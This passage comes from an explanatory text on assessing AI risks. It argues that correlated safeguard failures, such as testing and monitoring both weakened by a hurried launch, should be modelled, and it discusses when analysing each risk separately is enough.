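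Critics also object that the strengths of the links are guesses. They often are, but assuming independence is also a guess, that the strength is zero. A wrong guess matters if correcting it would change the decision. If pressure were high for 10 per cent of releases instead of 20, both safeguards would miss 2.9 per cent of faults, and if it were high for 40 per cent, they would miss 9.9 per cent. The estimate is therefore unreliable, but protecting monitoring from the pressure is still better than halving the faults that testing misses, unless pressure is high for fewer than about 3 per cent of releases. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about whole models, which may give different estimates of the damage but the same best remedy.

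In the simulation with five developers, a slight change to one developer altered the whole outcome, which is a reason not to rely too much on this kind of modelling. Some experts at the workshop doubted that complicated models were worth building from such poor data. Jackson and colleagues add that modelling dependence can introduce new quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. They also discuss using language models instead of scarce human experts to supply the numbers. This would be quick but somewhat circular, because the estimates would come from the kind of system being assessed.

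The number of possible links is a more practical obstacle. With *n* risks there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five risks have 10 pairs and 20 have 190. Counting each direction separately, 20 risks have 380 possible links. Few organisations could study them all, but they can set priorities. For example, a team that suspects three common causes can check each of the 20 risks against each cause, which takes 60 questions. It can then ask, for each of the two worst risks, whether any of the other 19 would make it more likely, which takes another 38. This approach could miss an important link between two lesser risks.

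Finally, a map that links many causes together may leave nobody to blame. A developer could point to the pressure of competition and blame the system for its own hurried launch. Whether this happens depends on how people use the map. An investigator can record who was able to change each link as well as what the link did. In the testing example, that means recording who set the launch date and who moved the monitoring staff. When Carlucci and colleagues checked whether published plans were complete, they looked for a named controller for every action and found that some duties had no public owner.

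### When separate analysis is enough

Many decisions do not depend on how risks are connected. An insurer or a council that needs only the expected number of harms can add up separate estimates for each risk, as long as each estimate already includes the effects of the other risks. This works even if the harms tend to happen in the same years. The connections matter when harms do more damage together than they would separately, as in the riverside town.

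Two safeguards cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, and this limit can also settle the question. If each fails once in 100 uses, and users could accept a joint failure that often, nobody needs to study what the safeguards have in common. The study matters if the standard is at most one joint failure in 5,000 uses. Independent safeguards would meet it, failing together once in 10,000 uses, but if a tenth of their failures shared a cause, they would fail together about once in 1,000.

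Analysing hazards one at a time is safe when the safeguards share no important cause of failure and the harm would stay where it started. An AI system that translates the labels in one museum nearly meets these conditions. If it makes a mistake, some visitors are misinformed, but no other system relies on the result.

Chin recommends traditional techniques for risks that follow a straight path from cause to harm, and methods such as STPA for those that involve feedback or cascades. He puts the use of AI to make biological weapons in the first group. That is reasonable for the attack itself, which is a series of steps that an event tree can represent. But the developer's safeguards, which might include filters, monitoring and checks on customers, can be connected, since a hurried launch could weaken all of them at once.

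An organisation can usually combine the two approaches. Touzet and colleagues recommend building fault or event trees first and then using them as the basis for a Bayesian network. With either approach, the developer in the example needs to know how often testing and monitoring miss faults. The extra work is to record those figures separately for hurried and unhurried releases.
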